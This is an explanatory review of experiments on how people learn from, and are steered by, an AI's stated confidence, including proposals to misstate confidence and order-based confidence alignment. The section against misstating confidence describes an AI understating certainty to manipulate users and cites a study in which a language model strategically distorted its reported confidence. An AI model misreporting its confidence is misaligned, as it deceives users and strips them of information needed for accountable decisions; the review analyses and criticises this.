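People can learn to mentally adjust an AI's stated confidence. *Learning to Trust* tested this with 200 people, who each judged 50 times whether an AI was right about which colour of moving dots was most common. There were equally many dots of each colour, so people could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant. They found out after each judgement whether it was correct.

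The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 questions | People's accuracy, last 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about equally well, but reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In the reversed-confidence group, 44% of people still had an accuracy of 60% or less over the last 20 questions, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

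Li and Steyvers model this learning with two quantities, a person's baseline trust *b* and their sensitivity *w* to the AI's confidence *c*. The person's belief *v* that the AI is right is then:

$$\operatorname{logit}(v)=b+w\,\operatorname{logit}(c)$$

After each question, the model adjusts *b* and *w* according to how far *v* was from the outcome. In the overconfident group, the estimates imply that people at first gave the AI about a 70% chance of being right when it stated 60% confidence. By the end, they gave it about 32%, which was still too high, because the AI was right only about 1% of the time when it stated 60%.

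Learning to discount the AI's confidence should weaken convergence if people's self-confidence converges because they treat the AI's confidence as evidence about the task. It may not help if they are imitating the numbers they see. The experiment can't show which is happening, because participants never gave answers of their own. It also relied on immediate feedback. In the earlier experiment on identifying cities, only about a quarter of people with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem.

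### Using confidence to steer people

In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately making people less confident in their own judgement when they would wrongly reject an AI's advice, and more confident when they would wrongly accept it. The researchers asked 121 people to predict whether share prices would rise or fall, based on short summaries of company earnings calls, and then showed them an AI's prediction.

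| When the person and the AI disagreed | High self-confidence: took the AI's answer | Low self-confidence: took the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| AI wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that perfect control over self-confidence could improve joint performance by 47.6% when the AI is right and 51.6% when it is wrong. These figures are relative changes in how often people took the AI's answer, such as the rise from 27.9% to 41.2%, not gains in overall accuracy. If disagreements in which the AI is right make up a fifth of all questions, a 13-point rise in acceptance would improve overall accuracy by less than three points.

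The estimate also assumes that changing someone's confidence would make them behave like people who were already more or less confident. More importantly, a system would have to know whether the AI was right before it could decide whether to raise or lower someone's confidence. If it knew that, it could correct the AI's answer. If it could only estimate how likely the AI was to be right, it could show people that likelihood.

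As a first step toward such a system, the researchers predicted whether people's confidence would be high or low, and were right about 67% of the time. These predictions do not show whether the confidence is justified. The researchers also wrote positive, neutral and negative versions of each summary and assigned them at random. People were more confident after reading a positive or negative version than a neutral one, but a more positive summary could also make them more likely to predict a rise, regardless of what the facts support.

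Li and colleagues propose giving overconfident people an AI that states lower confidence, so that convergence lowers their own. A rough calculation suggests the effect would be weak. Suppose someone is 73% confident on average but right only 64% of the time, and moves a fifth of the way toward the AI's stated confidence. An AI that states 55% would lower their confidence to about 69%. Lowering it to 64% would require an AI that states 28%, but on a yes/no question, anyone less than 50% sure of an answer should choose the other one.

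If the AI stated lower confidence, people would also ignore more good advice. In the city experiment, people adopted the AI's advice 57% of the time when it stated its true accuracy of 70%, and 40% of the time when it stated 60%. In the income task, when the AI and the person disagreed, the AI was right about three times as often. If adoption fell by the same 17 points in those disagreements, people would lose about eight correct answers in 300 questions. A four-point fall in self-confidence would gain them only about two, by the earlier estimate of how self-confidence affects overrides.

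### The case against misstating confidence

An AI that is 80% sure but says 55% to make its user more modest is deceiving that user, even if it helps them. The strongest argument for misstating confidence is that people already misread probabilities, so an accurate number does not guarantee an accurate impression. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people sometimes made better decisions when an AI overstated its confidence. If people tend to react too little to an AI's confidence, an exaggerated number might bring their beliefs closer to the truth.

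Fregosi and colleagues object that people also follow a highly confident AI when it is wrong, and that this is dangerous where a person is accountable for the decision. A doctor who has to justify a diagnosis needs to know how strong the evidence was, and can't know this if the system adjusts its stated confidence to influence the doctor.

Some distortions also destroy information. If an AI says 60% both when it is 60% sure and when it is 90% sure, people can't tell the two cases apart. If it instead always understates its confidence by 20 points, people can learn to add them back, given enough feedback. When a system adjusts its stated confidence to each user, 60% reflects different levels of confidence for different users, and its meaning changes whenever the system updates its assessment of the user.

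*The Confidence Game* (2026) examines such distortion in a game where an AI reports its confidence and a user can delegate decisions to it. Truthful reporting was not an equilibrium, because the AI could do better by misreporting. A current language model distorted its confidence in the same direction at nearly every level of belief. This eliminated most of the possible gains from delegation, mainly through a loss of information that even a perfectly sophisticated user could not recover. The model had strategic reasons to distort its confidence, unlike a system designed to help its user, but a user who sees only the number can't tell which kind of system produced it.

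Steering may also depend on keeping people uninformed about it. If people treat the AI's confidence as evidence, someone who learns that "55%" really means 80% will correct for it, and their own confidence will no longer fall. If people instead imitate the AI's confidence, steering might still work after they are told, but no experiment has tested this.

The objection is weaker for training that people have agreed to. Li and colleagues suggest that people with mental disorders that involve over- or underconfidence could practise with an AI whose confidence offsets their own. A patient who knows that the AI's confidence is part of an exercise isn't relying on it for a real decision. For everyday work, telling people how often their own answers were right addresses overconfidence more directly, without distorting the AI's stated confidence.

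### Agreement in order, not in level

Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that one kind of agreement between a person's confidence and an AI's can be useful. They call it "alignment", the word Li and colleagues use for convergence, but they mean something different. In their theory, confidence is how likely the person or the AI thinks the answer is to be yes. The two are perfectly aligned if the true chance of yes never falls when either one's confidence rises.

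In this invented example, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and the person and the AI are both well calibrated and make independent mistakes. Each cell gives the true chance that the answer is yes.

| | AI gives yes 20% | AI gives yes 60% | AI gives yes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives yes 30% | 10% | 39% | 79% |
| Person gives yes 70% | 37% | 78% | 95% |

The chance of yes rises along every row and down every column, so the person's confidence and the AI's are perfectly aligned, although their levels differ. To be right as often as possible, a person at 30% should answer yes only if the AI is at 90%, while a person at 70% should answer yes if the AI is at 60% or above. Whenever alignment is perfect, the best rule is to answer yes if the AI's confidence reaches a threshold that depends on the person's own confidence.

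This makes the rule easier to learn. With four levels of human confidence and ten of AI confidence, someone who knows nothing about the pattern has to learn the right decision for 40 combinations. Someone who knows the order is consistent has to learn only four thresholds, and each outcome provides information about several combinations.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure regret, the total benefit a person loses while learning, compared with using the best rule from the start. With *H* levels of human confidence, *B* levels of AI confidence and *T* decisions, regret without alignment can grow at least in proportion to the first expression below. With perfect alignment, a simple method keeps regret within a constant multiple of the second.

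$$\sqrt{H\,B\,T}\qquad\qquad\sqrt{H\,T\log T}$$

The second expression does not contain *B*, so an AI can state its confidence in fine steps without making the rule harder to learn.

The researchers tested the idea by running learning algorithms on data from two earlier studies of people working with AIs. Algorithms that used the order learned with less regret than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was imperfect. The exception was a task of judging from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, as in the income experiment. In the census task, the chance of yes did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence.

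None of this requires a person's confidence to move toward the AI's. If the AI in the example said 10%, 50% and 80% instead of 20%, 60% and 90%, the order would be the same and only the thresholds would change. But if the person copied a single level and said 70% every time, the two rows would merge. The order would still be consistent, but the person's stated confidence would add no information. When the AI gave "yes" a 60% chance, the best remaining rule would be to answer yes, which is right 60% of the time, compared with 70% if the decision also used the person's own confidence.

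Partial convergence might preserve the order of a person's ratings, but it could still slow learning. The theory assumes that the relationship between the two confidence levels and the outcome stays fixed. If working with the AI gradually raises a person's ratings, a rating of 70% means something different after a month than it did at the start, and the person has to relearn the thresholds. The theory also assumes that people find out the right answer after every decision.

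Designers can improve the order without misleading anyone. They can record people's confidence before showing them the AI's, record the outcomes, and adjust the AI's confidence so that it is accurate at each level of human confidence. Suppose the AI usually shows 80% confidence in yes, but yes is right only 65% of the time when the person is doubtful. The system would then show 65% in those cases. Its number would depend on the person's confidence, as in the steering proposals, but because that confidence is evidence about the answer.
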